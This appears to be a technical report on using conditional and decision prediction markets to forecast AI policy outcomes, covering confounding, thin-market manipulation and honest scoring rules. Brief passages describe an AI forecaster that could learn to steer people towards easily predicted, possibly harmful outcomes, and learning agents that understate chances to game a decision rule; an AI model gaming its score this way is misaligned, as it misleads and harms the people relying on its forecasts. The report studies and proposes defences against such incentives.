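Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that Edwards was behind and could have won the nomination only if he campaigned very well or the public warmed to his message. Either would have helped him in November too. If the party had simply given him the nomination because of the market price, he would have entered the general election as the candidate he was in January 2004, without a successful comeback, so the price does not show that the Democrats should have nominated him.

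A one-cent error barely changes the forecast for Kerry but moves the forecast for Clark by 15 points, because Clark's contracts were so cheap. This fragility matters as much for AI policy. If a pause law had a 1.5% chance of passing, a one-cent error in the price of "law and disaster" would move the probability of disaster given the law by 67 points.

### What would count as a speed limit

People may disagree about whether an AI policy condition has been met, whereas everybody could agree on who the nominee was. Every ambiguous case adds another kind of possible world to those the conditional price averages over.

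On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build their own successors with no human intervention or understanding. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the central idea, which is that nobody could use a significantly more capable new frontier model to improve future ones until a waiting period had passed. The wait would initially be perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it.

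Suppose a market opens on the chance of an AI disaster by 2030, given that "a speed limit on AI self-improvement becomes law in the United States by the end of 2027". Several plausible events would start an argument:

- California passes a 60-day waiting period and Congress does nothing. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed, according to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.
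- Congress gives an agency the power to impose a wait, and by the deadline the agency has not used it.
- Congress lets the agency block the training of models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards, which Amodei also proposes. That might slow self-improvement more than a waiting period would, but the law would contain no waiting period.

The organiser could accept all of these, but then the price would average over very different worlds. Say a state law has a 12% chance of passing, with a 6% risk of disaster if it does, while a federal law has a 3% chance of passing, with a 20% risk if it does. If either law counts and the two never both pass, the correct price is (0.12 × 6% + 0.03 × 20%)/0.15, or 8.8%, which is no use to anyone deciding on either law.

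The federal figure could well be higher. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but that a bill still needs the signature of a president who has tried to curtail state AI laws. If he signed a strict federal law, traders might suspect that a frightening incident had changed his mind, whereas they would have much less reason to suspect an incident if a state passed a strict law.

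Voluntary steps are even harder to define. Anthropic has adopted a waiting period under which it will not apply a new model that advances the frontier to research on improving later models for the first 14 days after training (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei recommends requiring by law, and Häggström calls it wholly inadequate. It would still have met the condition of a market conditional on "a leading laboratory adopts a waiting period", unless the market's rules set a minimum length.

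A market conditional on "a leading laboratory pauses training in 2026" would have had a different problem. According to Parekh, OpenAI disclosed on 30 November that it had paused training its most capable models in September. For about two months, some OpenAI employees would have known that the condition had been met, but outside traders would not. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model from November to January, and it is unclear whether this counts as a pause. Amodei's essay calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* that he also says the delay was not prompted by a safety incident or any credible concern about one. Traders who believed him would have less reason to raise their estimate of the danger.

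TradeSports had a dispute of this kind over a much simpler event, whether the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would depart the Palestinian state by the end of 2005. When he fell ill in late 2004, traders argued over whether going to Paris for treatment, or dying, counted as departing under the contract. The exchange ruled that his death counted but the trip for treatment did not.

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has estimated the effect of the waiting period without a market. Its model assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and, generously, that it covers every incremental improvement. Under those assumptions, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. The uncertainty is wide and the estimate depends on the model, but it measures the right quantity, because the modellers impose the rule regardless of what would have led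 to it. Prices in a conditional market could easily imply the opposite effect. Legislators are more likely to pass such a rule if AI is already improving itself quickly, so traders might correctly expect earlier automation if it passes.

### Unlikely conditions and refunds

So far this report has treated prices as correct forecasts for the worlds where the condition holds. When a policy is unlikely, prices conditional on it may not be accurate even for those worlds, because traders don't profit from correcting them.

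If a contract on a disaster given some AI law trades at 20 cents, a buyer puts up 20 cents and a seller 80 cents. The money is locked up for a year, until everybody knows whether the law has passed. If a savings account would have paid 4%, the buyer gives up 0.8 cents of interest and the seller 3.2 cents. A trader's expected gain is the size of the price error times the chance that the law passes. The table shows how wrong the price must be before correcting it earns more than the lost interest, ignoring the longer wait if the law does pass.

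| Chance of the law | Buying pays if the true conditional probability is above | Selling pays if it is below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21.6% | 13.6% |
| 14% | 25.7% | never |
| 1.5% | 73.3% | never |

If the law has a 1.5% chance of passing, a price of 20 cents can persist when the true probability of disaster if it passes is anywhere from zero to 73%. A seller certain that no disaster would follow would expect to make only 0.3 cents, less than a tenth of the interest she gave up. Paying interest on stakes would solve that problem, but 0.3 cents on an 80-cent stake is still a poor reward for studying an obscure law.

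As Hanson describes, a trader can split a dollar into one asset that pays if the law passes and another that pays if it fails. Selling the second for about 98.5 cents frees most of her money and leaves only 1.5 cents at stake. But the conditional probability is then a ratio of two very low prices, as it was for Clark, and markets are inaccurate at very low prices.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that markets tend to overprice unlikely events and showed how trading costs can cause this. If an event has a 3% chance, a dealer with costs of one cent buys at 2 cents and sells at 4. Traders who also have costs of one cent buy only if they think the chance is above 5% and sell only if they think it is below 1%. Mistaking 3% for 5% is a proportionally smaller error than mistaking it for 1%, so buyers will probably outnumber sellers, and the dealer will raise the price.

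Slight overpricing can greatly distort a conditional forecast. If a contract on "law and disaster" should cost 0.3 cents and one on "law" should cost 1.5 cents, the probability of disaster given the law is 0.3/1.5, or 20%. If both contracts are overpriced by one cent, the implied probability rises to 1.3/2.5, or 52%.

### Pushing a thin market

A trader may also move the price on purpose. Many economists have thought this hardly matters, because other traders profit by pushing the price back. In October 2004 a large sale drove the TradeSports contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 53 to 10, but the effect was gone within a day.

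Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a field experiment on Manifold to test whether smaller pushes also fade. Manifold has many small markets and had about 10,000 active users at the time. In each of 817 markets, they randomly chose whether to bet enough on "yes" to raise the price by five percentage points, bet enough on "no" to lower it by five, or do nothing. Because the choice was random and unrelated to any news, any lasting difference between the groups came from the bets. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

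Other traders undid part of each push, fairly quickly in the first week and more slowly afterwards. But after 60 days, prices were still higher in the "yes" group and lower in the "no" group than they would have been without the pushes. Markets with more traders, more activity or a matching market on another platform were harder to move. A follow-up in markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

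Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the price changes they caused may have lasted because they were small. A price that moves from 40% to 45% still looks plausible, and later traders may think that whoever moved it had information. But a heavily traded contract that falls from 53% to 10% looks like a bargain.

Moving the price slightly also costs little. On the Manifold markets studied, an automated dealer holds a stock of "yes" shares and a stock of "no" shares. When a trader spends x on "yes", the dealer adds x shares to each stock, then gives the trader enough "yes" shares to return the product of the two stocks to its previous value. The price of "yes" is the dealer's "no" shares divided by all its shares. If the dealer starts with 100 shares of each kind (an invented size), the price is 50%. Raising it to 55% costs 10.6 units of currency and buys 20.1 "yes" shares. If 50% was the right price,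 those shares are worth 10.05 units on average, so the trader loses about half a unit on average by moving the price.

Manipulation costs even less in a conditional market, because the organiser refunds the manipulator, like every other trader, if the condition isn't met. If the condition has a 1.5% chance of being met, her expected loss is less than a hundredth of a unit, plus whatever she could have earned on the money while it was tied up.

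Five points is more than the true effect of a pause in the worked example, which was 3.6 points. A lobby group that wanted a pause to look harmful could target a market with few traders and no equivalent market on another site. Most markets about a particular AI law would probably meet both conditions.

### Bets nobody can collect

Many people who want forecasts about AI policy worry most about human extinction. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless to buyers, who would not be alive to collect, and poses no risk to sellers, who would never have to pay. Its price should therefore be close to zero whether the risk of extinction is one in a million or one in two, however the organiser words the condition.

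Markets have to use a proxy, such as a disaster with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But a trader still cares only about the worlds where money is useful to her, and this can distort the proxy's price. The next table uses invented numbers and has a lottery decide whether there is a pause, so there is no confounder.

| | No disaster | Disaster that traders survive | Extinction | Price of a disaster contract |
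|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 85% | 14% | 1% | 14.1% |
| No pause | 80% | 10% | 10% | 11.1% |

Without a pause, a buyer collects in 10% of worlds and loses her stake in 80%. The other 10% end in extinction, where the payout doesn't matter to her or the seller, so the fair price is 10/90, or 11.1%. The pause cuts the total chance of disaster from 20% to 15% and the chance of extinction from 10% to 1%, but it raises the price because it turns some extinctions into smaller disasters, and buyers can collect only on those.

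A proxy also has to be something an organiser can observe. Wolfers and Zitzewitz give the example of a market on the crime rate in Baghdad, which would have to settle on reported crime. Reports might fall as crime got worse if people stopped going to the police. Counts of reported AI incidents have the same problem, and the policy itself may change how many incidents become public. Amodei's proposed legislation would make companies disclose serious incidents involving their models. A contract that counted publicly reported incidents could therefore trade higher conditional on such a law even if the law made incidents rarer.

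## Why traders misreport when the best price decides

A government that promises to pass whichever of two laws has the better price removes much of the confounding described so far. But it also lets anyone who can move a price change which law passes, and therefore which bets stand and which the organiser refunds. In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm worked out how traders would use this power. Hanson had promoted such markets for more than a decade by then, but Oesterheld and Conitzer write in *Decision Scoring Rules* that they know of nobody who had pointed out the problem earlier.

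### One expert and no confounder

Othman and Sandholm start with a single expert. A principal, such as a company or a government, must choose one of several actions and wants one particular outcome. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) gives the example of a television network that can air only one of two new shows and wants ten million viewers. The expert reports each show's chance of success. The network chooses a show by a decision rule that the expert knows, airs it, counts the viewers and pays her according to a scoring rule. She is risk-neutral and cares which show airs and how it does only because they affect her pay.

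Only the expert's report influences the network's choice, so there is no confounder. A show has the same chance of reaching ten million viewers whether the network picks it because of the report or somebody forces the network to air it. In the earlier notation, P(Y | A) = P(Y | do(A)). If the network still picks the worse show, the expert's incentives are the cause.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

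Under a strictly proper scoring rule, an expert expects to earn less from any false report than from an honest one. Othman and Sandholm proved that no such rule exists if the decision rule is deterministic, meaning that the same report always leads to the same action. The problem is that nobody observes the outcome of an action that isn't taken, such as how a show would have done if it had aired.

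A short proof uses only nine possible reports, which give each of the two shows a 20%, 50% or 80% chance. Any deterministic rule must pick the same show for at least five of the nine. Only three figures are possible for that show, so two of the five reports, R and S, must give it the same figure and differ only in their figure for the other show.

Suppose one expert believes R and another believes S. The network airs the same show whether it receives R or S, and the experts agree about that show's chances. Submitting R is therefore worth as much to one expert as to the other, and the same is true of S. But a strictly proper rule would have to make R worth more than S to the first expert and S worth more than R to the second, which is impossible.

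Othman and Sandholm therefore settled for a weaker standard, which they call quasi-strict properness. An honest report must earn the expert at least as much as any other, and a report that misstates the chosen action's chance of success must earn her strictly less. She may still earn as much as an honest expert if she misstates only a rejected action's chance. Most principals could accept this, since they mainly need the best action and an honest forecast for it.

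### Scores that reward predictability

Many common scoring rules fail even the weaker standard. Suppose the network uses the MAX rule, so it airs whichever show has the higher reported chance. The true chances are 50% for the first show and 25% for the second. Under a logarithmic rule, the network pays the expert 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome.

If the forecaster is honest, the network airs the first show and she earns 1 + log 0.5, or 0.70, whether it succeeds or fails. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson 2024) shows that she can earn more by reporting 20% for the first show and the true 25% for the second. The network then airs the second show, and she earns 0.40 if it succeeds and 0.875 if it fails, or 0.756 on average. Her false 20% is never scored because the first show never airs, and the network's chance of success falls from 50% to 25%.

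The expert prefers the second show because its result is easier to predict. The quadratic rule from the first section has the same flaw, since an honest expert would expect 50 cents from the first show and 62.5 cents from the second. Every strictly proper rule that treats success and failure symmetrically has this flaw, because honest forecasts earn least when the chance is 50%. Hudson is concerned about AI systems used as forecasters, because a capable system trained on such a score could learn to steer people towards outcomes that are easy to predict, including some very bad ones.

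### Paying the expert for success

Othman and Sandholm constructed an asymmetric rule that avoids this. If the expert reports a chance r for the chosen action, she receives

r − r²/2 if the action succeeds, and

−r²/2 if it fails.

Chen and Kash's version of the rule doubles every payment, which doesn't change anyone's incentives. If the true chance is q, her expected pay is qr − r²/2, which peaks at q²/2 when r = q. Reporting honestly on the first show earns her 12.5 cents on average. Steering the network to the second would earn her at most 3.1 cents on average, so she has no reason to do it.

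Oesterheld and Conitzer explain rules of this kind as a sale of shares that each pay $1 if the action succeeds. The price starts near zero and rises steadily as the expert buys, reaching 50 cents when she holds half a share. If she thinks the action has a 50% chance of success, she stops there, having spent 12.5 cents. The number of shares she buys reveals her forecast, and owning them makes her want the principal to succeed. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every proper rule for eliciting a recommendation and a forecast for it amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in success, and never lets her profit from failure.

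With only two outcomes, success and failure, the asymmetric rule lets a principal use one expert's predictions to take the best action deterministically. Othman and Sandholm ruled out doing this with a symmetric score, or making the expert strictly honest about the rejected actions as well. People sometimes overstate their result. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026), for example, summarises it as showing that a principal cannot use one expert's predictions to take the best action deterministically.

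The rule depends on the principal using MAX or something close to it. According to Chen and Kash, Othman and Sandholm showed that a deterministic decision rule must switch between actions only where their chances are equal. Many governments would want a safety margin, and Hanson's own proposal passes a policy only if its price is clearly higher. Suppose a government will replace an existing law only if the new one is at least 10 points more likely to succeed. The true chances are 50% for the old law and 55% for the new one, so the government should keep the old law, and an honest expert would earn 12.5 cents. But if she reports 44% for the old law, the government switches and she earns 15.1 cents.

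### Why the same rule fails in a market

Under a market scoring rule, the organiser pays each trader the score of her forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced. In an ordinary prediction market, a trader can't change the expected size of that deduction, but in a decision market it depends on which action the principal takes. If she changes the principal's choice, she also changes which old forecast the organiser compares with hers, and she earns most if that forecast was badly wrong.

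Othman and Sandholm's example has two actions, which could be two AI regulations. Law A would require licences to train the largest models, and law B would require companies to report serious incidents. Success means no AI disaster by the end of 2030. The government has promised to pass whichever law has the higher price, and the organiser uses the asymmetric rule. The prices are 80 cents for A and 20 cents for B. The last trader before the close knows that the true chances of success are 80% under A and 75% under B. The table shows three things she could do.

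| Prices she leaves for A and B | Law that passes | Chance of success | Her expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80¢ and 75¢ (honest) | A | 80% | 0¢ |
| 80¢ and 81¢ | B | 75% | 14.9¢ |
| 74¢ and 75¢ | B | 75% | 15.1¢ |

If she is honest, the government passes A and she earns nothing, because she didn't change A's price and the organiser voids her large and useful correction to B. If she pushes B to 81 cents instead, the government passes B, which raises the risk of a disaster from 20% to 25%. She then gains 30 cents if there is no disaster and loses 31 cents if there is one, for an average gain of about 15 cents. She has no outside stake in either law. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the result applies to a neutral trader who knows everything relevant.

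Suppose another trader with the same beliefs finds A at 80 cents and B at 81. If she corrects B to 75 cents, the government passes A and the organiser refunds her trade, so she makes nothing. Chen and Kash conclude that a market can get stuck at wrong prices like these. She could make about a fifth of a cent by lowering B to 75 cents and A to 74, but the government would still pass B.

The third row of the table pays slightly better than the second, but it is riskier for the trader. A later trader could profit by raising A back to 80 cents. The government would then pass A, and the first trader would lose about a fifth of a cent on her false price for A instead of gaining 15 cents. Overpricing B is safer because she gets her money back if the government passes A anyway.

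A trader who is sure of moving last can earn at most half the square of the error in a law's price if that law passes. She can get either law passed by lowering the price of the other, so she has the government pass the one whose price had the larger error, whether or not it is the better law.

Letting the best price decide also discourages warnings. Chen and colleagues imagine a company choosing between solar and wind power, with prices that imply a 2/3 chance of profit from solar and 2/5 from wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. If she reports both beliefs honestly, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing for the warning. If she instead claims that wind has no chance, while still reporting 1/3 for solar, the company invests in solar, and under the symmetric quadratic rule she expects to earn 2/9 of a dollar.

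### How bad a law a trader can get passed

If a trader avoids risk by leaving A's price alone, the asymmetric rule limits the harm from misreporting. Overpricing B is profitable only if the error in B's old price was larger than the gap between the two laws' chances of success. In the example, B's price was 55 points too low and its chance of success was only 5 points below A's, so the trade was very profitable. Since a price can't fall below zero, a trader could never gain by overpricing a law with less than a 40% chance of success to beat one with an 80% chance.

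The logarithmic market scoring rule, a popular version of Hanson's market, has no such limit. Suppose B's true chance is 30% and its price is 1 cent. Under the asymmetric rule, a trader who raised the price to 81 cents would lose about 9 cents on average. Under the logarithmic rule (with natural logarithms, in dollars), she would gain about 16 cents. A forecast near zero gets an extremely low logarithmic score if the event happens, so a trader can earn a great deal by replacing one. As long as B has some chance of success, a low enough starting price makes it worth pushing B above A.

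The limit under the asymmetric rule doesn't apply to a trader who is certain to be last, because she can lower A's price at no cost. If B has a 10% chance of succeeding and a price of zero, she can set A's price at 9 cents and B's at 10. She earns half a cent, and the government passes B, which will probably fail, instead of A, which would probably succeed.

Markets on AI policy are likely to have pricing errors large enough to make misreporting profitable, because the markets may be thin and the differences between policies may be small. In the pause example, where the gap is 3.6 points, a trader could gain by pushing the worse option into the lead whenever its price was more than 3.6 points too low.

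### Changing how the organiser pays

Othman and Sandholm suggested choosing a scoring rule that keeps the gain from manipulation small. Chen and Kash note that this reduces the incentive without eliminating it.

Chen and Kash also discuss paying each trader without subtracting the previous forecast's score. Each trader then faces the same incentives as the single expert. In the example, the last trader would expect 32 cents if the government passed A and at most 28 cents if it passed B, so she would report honestly. But the organiser would owe every trader a full payment. A hundred traders who all reported 80% for A would cost an expected $32, even if ninety-nine of them had added nothing. Under the usual market rule, the organiser would owe at most 50 cents however many people traded. Chen and Kash suggest offering the full payment only occasionally, perhaps to one randomly selected trader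 an hour or a day. That would limit the cost, but it helps only if a trader with this offer arrives while the prices are wrong and nobody distorts them again before the close.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's results suggest that this expense is hard to avoid. With several experts, they find that a fully reliable scheme cannot, in general, pay experts according to how much they changed the principal's mind. It also can't let them short shares in the principal's success, which would let them profit from its failure. An ordinary market does both, since a trader who thinks a law's price is too high makes money by selling, and collects if the law fails.

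Hudson solves this by having two experts forecast every action and paying each her own score minus the other's. For each action, the principal relies on the more favourable of the two forecasts. If both experts know the true chances, neither gains by steering the principal towards a predictable action, because that raises both scores equally. In the television example, an expert who reported 20% for the first show would also fail to stop the network airing it, because the other expert would report 50%. She would lose money for being the less accurate of the two.

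The proof requires both experts to have the same information, but people trade in markets largely because they know different things. If one expert honestly but wrongly thinks law B has a 20% chance and the other knows it is 75%, the better-informed expert is in the same position as the last trader. She can report 81%, get B passed and profit from her rival's mistake. Hudson names the shared-information assumption as the main theoretical gap and considers it less worrying when both forecasts come from one AI model. In a small simulation, scoring two slightly different forecasts from the same model against each other prevented manipulation.

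### Would real traders do this?

The last trader in the example knows both true chances, knows that nobody will trade after her, and knows that the government will keep its promise. Real traders would be less sure of all three.

Chen and Kash consider a trader who trusts the market to reach the right prices in the end, whatever she does. She thinks she can't affect which law passes, so she has nothing to gain from a false price. She expects the law she believes is better to pass, so she can profit from correcting its price and reports honestly on it. She has no particular reason to correct the other law's price, but that does little harm if that law is in fact worse. Chen and Kash also show that the same asymmetric rule works for trusting traders and, in many situations, for traders who think only about their present trade.

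This reply is weakest just before the close, when few later traders are left to trust. An organiser could close the market at a random time so that nobody knows who will trade last. That would deter a trader from marking down A, since someone might correct the price at her expense. It would deter her much less from overpricing B. Compared with an honest correction to 75 cents, overpricing B costs her at most about a fifth of a cent if B would have passed anyway, and nothing if the government passes A.

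Traders may also disagree. Chen and Kash imagine a trader who arrives when law A is priced at 80 cents and law B at 81, and who believes the true chances are 79% and 74%. She thinks both prices are wrong, so she has a reason to change at least one of them whichever law she expects to pass, and the market is no longer stuck. But she gains little by being honest. Suppose she is the last trader. If she corrects both prices, the government passes A and she expects to make 0.005 cents. If she instead lowers B to 74 cents and A to 73, the government passes B and she expects to make about 0.25 cents, or 49 times as much. Disagreement helps more when a trader thinks the better law is badly underpriced. A trader who believed A had a 90% chance would expect to make half a cent by raising its price to 90 cents, and the government would then pass A.

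Some evidence suggests that the problem is real but depends on the setting. In simulations in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), most software agents that learned by trial and error under a deterministic rule ended up reporting honestly, but some learned to selectively understate an action's chances, much as Othman and Sandholm predicted. Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel studied human traders in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* and found manipulation when one person traded alone but not when a second trader was present.

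A second trader makes manipulation harder to plan but doesn't make false forecasts for the rejected law easier to check. If the government never passes the law with the lower price, nobody can lose money by misstating that law's chances. Chen and Kash's theorem on which decision rules allow strict honesty therefore also covers rules that sometimes choose at random.

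## How random choice restores honest prices

A forecaster can safely lie about an option only if the decision maker is sure to reject it. If the decision maker instead chooses by lottery and gives every option at least a small chance, any forecast might be tested. In 2011, Chen and Kash worked out how to pay a single expert under such a lottery. The same year, they solved the harder problem of paying traders in a market, working with Mike Ruberry and Victor Shnayder. A 2014 article combined the two results.

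### Paying more for rare tests

Suppose the television network from the earlier example, whose two shows have true chances of 50% and 25%, pays its expert by the quadratic rule but now airs the show with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other show 10% of the time. The table compares honest forecasts with the earlier lie of reporting 20% for the first show.

| Her forecasts for the two shows | Expected pay, ordinary score | Expected pay, score divided by the show's chance of airing |
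|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% (honest) | 51.3¢ | 112.5¢ |
| 20% and 25% | 59.5¢ | 94.5¢ |

With the ordinary score, she still does better by lying, because the network tests her false forecast only one time in ten. In the last column, the network divides her score by the probability that it would air the show it did. This multiplies the score for the unlikely show by 10 and the score for the likely one by 1.11, so she does better by forecasting honestly.

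The division works because the chances cancel. Let D(a) be the chance that the decision maker takes option a, and let s(a) be the expected ordinary score of the forecast for that option. The expert's expected pay is

Σ D(a) × s(a)/D(a) = Σ s(a).

She expects to earn as much as if the network aired both shows and scored both forecasts in full. Changing the lottery doesn't change this sum, so she has no reason to influence the lottery. Each s(a) is highest when the forecast for that option is honest, so she does best by forecasting honestly for every option.

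Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions he rarely marks, unless every question has some chance of being marked and he gives more weight to the ones he is less likely to choose.

A decision rule has full support if it gives every option a chance above zero, whatever the forecasts. Any such rule can make honest forecasting the only best strategy, because the decision maker can take any strictly proper scoring rule and divide the score by the probability of the option chosen. Full support ensures that this probability is never zero.

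### The theorem of Chen and Kash

Dividing an ordinary score is only one way to make honesty pay. Chen and Kash described all of them. Suppose the expert's report R gives a chance r(a, o) for each outcome o under each option a. The decision maker takes option a with chance D(a) and pays her S(a, o) if outcome o follows. Honesty is then always a best policy if and only if, for every option with a chance above zero,

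S(a, o) = G(R) − Σ r(b, w) g(b, w) + g(a, o)/D(a).

G(R) is the expected pay of an expert who believes R and reports it. G must be convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. The term g(a, o) is the slope of G with respect to r(a, o), and it must be zero for any option that has no chance of being chosen. The sum runs over all options b and outcomes w. The first two terms are fixed once the expert has reported, so only the last depends on what happens.

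The reason for the convexity is geometric. Once the expert has submitted a report, the lottery and the payments are fixed. Her expected pay is then a sum of terms of the form

(chance of taking a) × (chance of o under a) × (payment for a and o).

For any given report, this sum is a linear function of her beliefs about the options, so each possible report has its own straight line. An expert who is always honest must always be on the highest line. The upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upwards, so G is convex.

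The division comes from the slope of these lines. As the expert's belief in outcome o under option a rises, her expected pay rises at a rate of D(a) × S(a, o). If the option is unlikely to be chosen, the decision maker must make the payment larger to get the same slope. If the option has no chance of being chosen, the slope is zero whatever the payment, so her expected pay cannot depend on what she believes about that option.

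Honest reporting is the expert's only optimal strategy if G is strictly convex, meaning that its graph contains no straight segments. With full support, any strictly convex G works, such as the sum of the squares of all the reported chances. The asymmetric rule that pays an expert for success under MAX is also a case of the theorem, with G equal to the square of the highest reported chance of success. This G doesn't depend on the other options' chances, so experts can misstate those without lowering their expected payment. Frongillo and Kash's *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) later derived the result from a general theory of truthful reporting.

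Chen and Kash also identified a large class of rules, including all deterministic ones, that can never make honesty the only best policy. A rule is in this class if two reports that differ only about options with no chance of being chosen lead to the same lottery. Suppose a government draws lots among laws with at least a 50% reported chance of success. It will draw between the first two of three laws whether an expert reports 80%, 60% and 40% or 80%, 60% and 10%, and no payment can give her a reason to choose one of these reports over the other.

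Their first paper left open what happens with rules that lack full support but fall outside this class. One example is a proportional rule, which takes each option with a probability proportional to its reported chance of success. It never takes an option with a reported chance of 0%, yet a single expert can still have a strict reason to be honest. The 2014 article showed that reports that rule out an option must be rare, in the sense that some tiny change to any such report would give every option a chance of being taken. Chen and colleagues doubt that this freedom to avoid some options has much practical use.

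### Why randomness alone is not enough

Chen and Kash also left open whether any lottery could give traders in a market good incentives. Othman and Sandholm had already remarked that a small chance of choosing at random does not help, and their own example shows why. Laws A and B are priced at 80 and 20 cents, and their true chances of success are 80% and 75%. Suppose the government passes the higher-priced law 95% of the time and the other law 5% of the time, but the organiser pays traders in the usual way. An honest last trader earns 0.8 cents on average, because her correction to B's price counts only 5% of the time. If she instead raises B to 81 cents, B becomes the higher-priced law and she earns 14.2 cents on average.

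A large random element can fail too. Chen and Kash tried the proportional rule in a market, with payments that make a single expert honest. If r₁ and r₂ are the reported chances of success for laws A and B, the payments are

2(r₁ + r₂) − (r₁² + r₂²) if the law that passes succeeds, and

−(r₁² + r₂²) if it fails.

Now suppose the prices are 80 and 70 cents and both are right. Ideally, a trader who agrees with them would do nothing. But if she moves both to 75 cents, she makes half a cent whatever happens. The prices still add up to $1.50, but the sum of their squares falls from 1.13 to 1.125.

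Her false report lowers her own expected score from $1.13 to $1.125. But the market also deducts the score of the forecast she replaced, and by changing the lottery she lowers that expected deduction from $1.13 to $1.12. This is worse than the trick with laws A and B in one respect, because the market had already reached the right prices and she made them wrong. The government can no longer tell which law is better, and a later trader with the same beliefs would lose half a cent by putting the prices back.

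### The solution for markets

The payments in this example do contain a division, but by the wrong number. They score the old forecast with the lottery that the old prices would have produced, although the government will use the lottery that the final prices produce. Chen and colleagues solved the problem by waiting until the market closes and dividing both scores by the final chance. If the decision maker takes option a, each trader receives

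[score of her forecast for a − score of the forecast she replaced] / D(a),

and nothing for her forecasts on other options. D(a) cancels in her expected pay, as it did for the single expert, and this time it cancels from the deduction as well. With the quadratic score, the trader who moves both prices to 75 cents now loses a cent on average.

Their solar and wind example, with prices of 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind, shows the effect of the change. The last trader thought solar had only a 1/3 chance. When the company always chose the option with the higher price, this trader could expect to earn 2/9 of a dollar by claiming that wind had no chance, and nothing by being honest.

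Suppose instead that the company takes the option with the worse price 5% of the time, multiplies payments on that option by 20, and divides payments on the other option by 0.95.

| | Honest about wind (2/5) | Claims wind has no chance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the company picks solar | 5% | 95% |
| Expected gain from correcting solar | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Expected gain on wind | 0 | −8/25 |
| Total | +22.2¢ | −9.8¢ |

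Her honest warning about solar now earns her 2/9 of a dollar, even though it will probably lead the company to choose wind. Lying about wind does not increase her earnings on solar, and it costs her a further 8/25 of a dollar because the company chooses wind one time in twenty and then multiplies her loss on the false forecast by twenty.

Full support is also necessary in a market, because nobody can test a forecast for an option that has no chance of being chosen. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarises the result by saying that honesty returns "exactly when" the decision maker randomises over every option and corrects the scores for it. That is true of strict honesty about every option in a market, but a single expert can be honest about the chosen option without any randomisation.

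The lottery gives a decision maker some freedom. A government can require a safety margin, such as a 10-point lead, before it favours a new law, or set the lottery's odds only after seeing the final prices. Chen and colleagues point out that traders don't need to know the decision rule in advance, as long as they believe that every option will have some chance of being chosen and that the organiser will divide payouts by that chance.

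### A correction for confounding as well

Dividing by the option's chance can also remove confounding. In the pause example, the government pauses 50% of the time if a warning sign appears and 5% of the time if it doesn't, and the market prices a catastrophe at 14.9% given a pause and 7.0% given no pause. If the government draws lots with those chances and the organiser divides every payment by the chance that applied, payments after a pause are doubled if there was a warning sign and multiplied by 20 if there wasn't.

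The sign appears with a pause in 10% of worlds, which now carry a total weight of 20. A pause without a sign happens in 4% of worlds, which now carry a total weight of 80. The correct price given a pause is therefore 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%. The same calculation gives 9.2% for no pause. These are the interventional probabilities, and the pause now correctly looks beneficial. Statisticians call this method inverse probability weighting.

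The correction requires an actual lottery with known chances. When legislators instead vote in response to a warning sign, they do not publish the chance that they would have voted differently. If an estimate of that chance omitted something they knew, some of the confounding would remain.

### What honest payments do not guarantee

As with ordinary market scoring rules, the proof covers only myopic traders. Chen and colleagues show that their market gives traders the same expected pay as a set of separate prediction markets, one for each option, so some results about those markets carry over. For example, under certain conditions, prices eventually reflect everything traders know, even if the traders plan ahead.

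But this result carries over only if what a trader knows about one option is independent of how the others would turn out. Chen and colleagues leave the other cases open, and most AI policy questions are among them. For example, a trader who learns that a new model is more dangerous than people think has learned about the risk both with and without a pause.

The theorems also assume that traders don't care which option wins, but an employee of an AI laboratory might accept a loss in the market to prevent a pause. In *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, Monroe and Waggoner (2024) study a related case in which the same people forecast the effects of several projects and then vote on them. Their voting system gives every project some chance of being chosen, so forecasting payments can be divided by that chance, and nobody can increase her forecasting income by changing her vote.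 To deter false forecasts from people who want a certain project, Monroe and Waggoner make the penalties for misreporting large compared with what any one person could gain from the choice. This might work for a local park, but a laboratory could gain billions of dollars from avoiding a pause.

### The price of honesty

The decision maker must sometimes choose an option it believes is worse. In the energy example, the company invests in solar 5% of the time, although the market gives it a lower chance of profit. This does little harm, because solar's chance is only about 7 points lower. With AI policy, a 5% lottery could do much more harm. If the warning sign in the pause example has already appeared, the risk of catastrophe is 20% with a pause and 30% without one. A 5% chance of not pausing would add half a percentage point to that risk.

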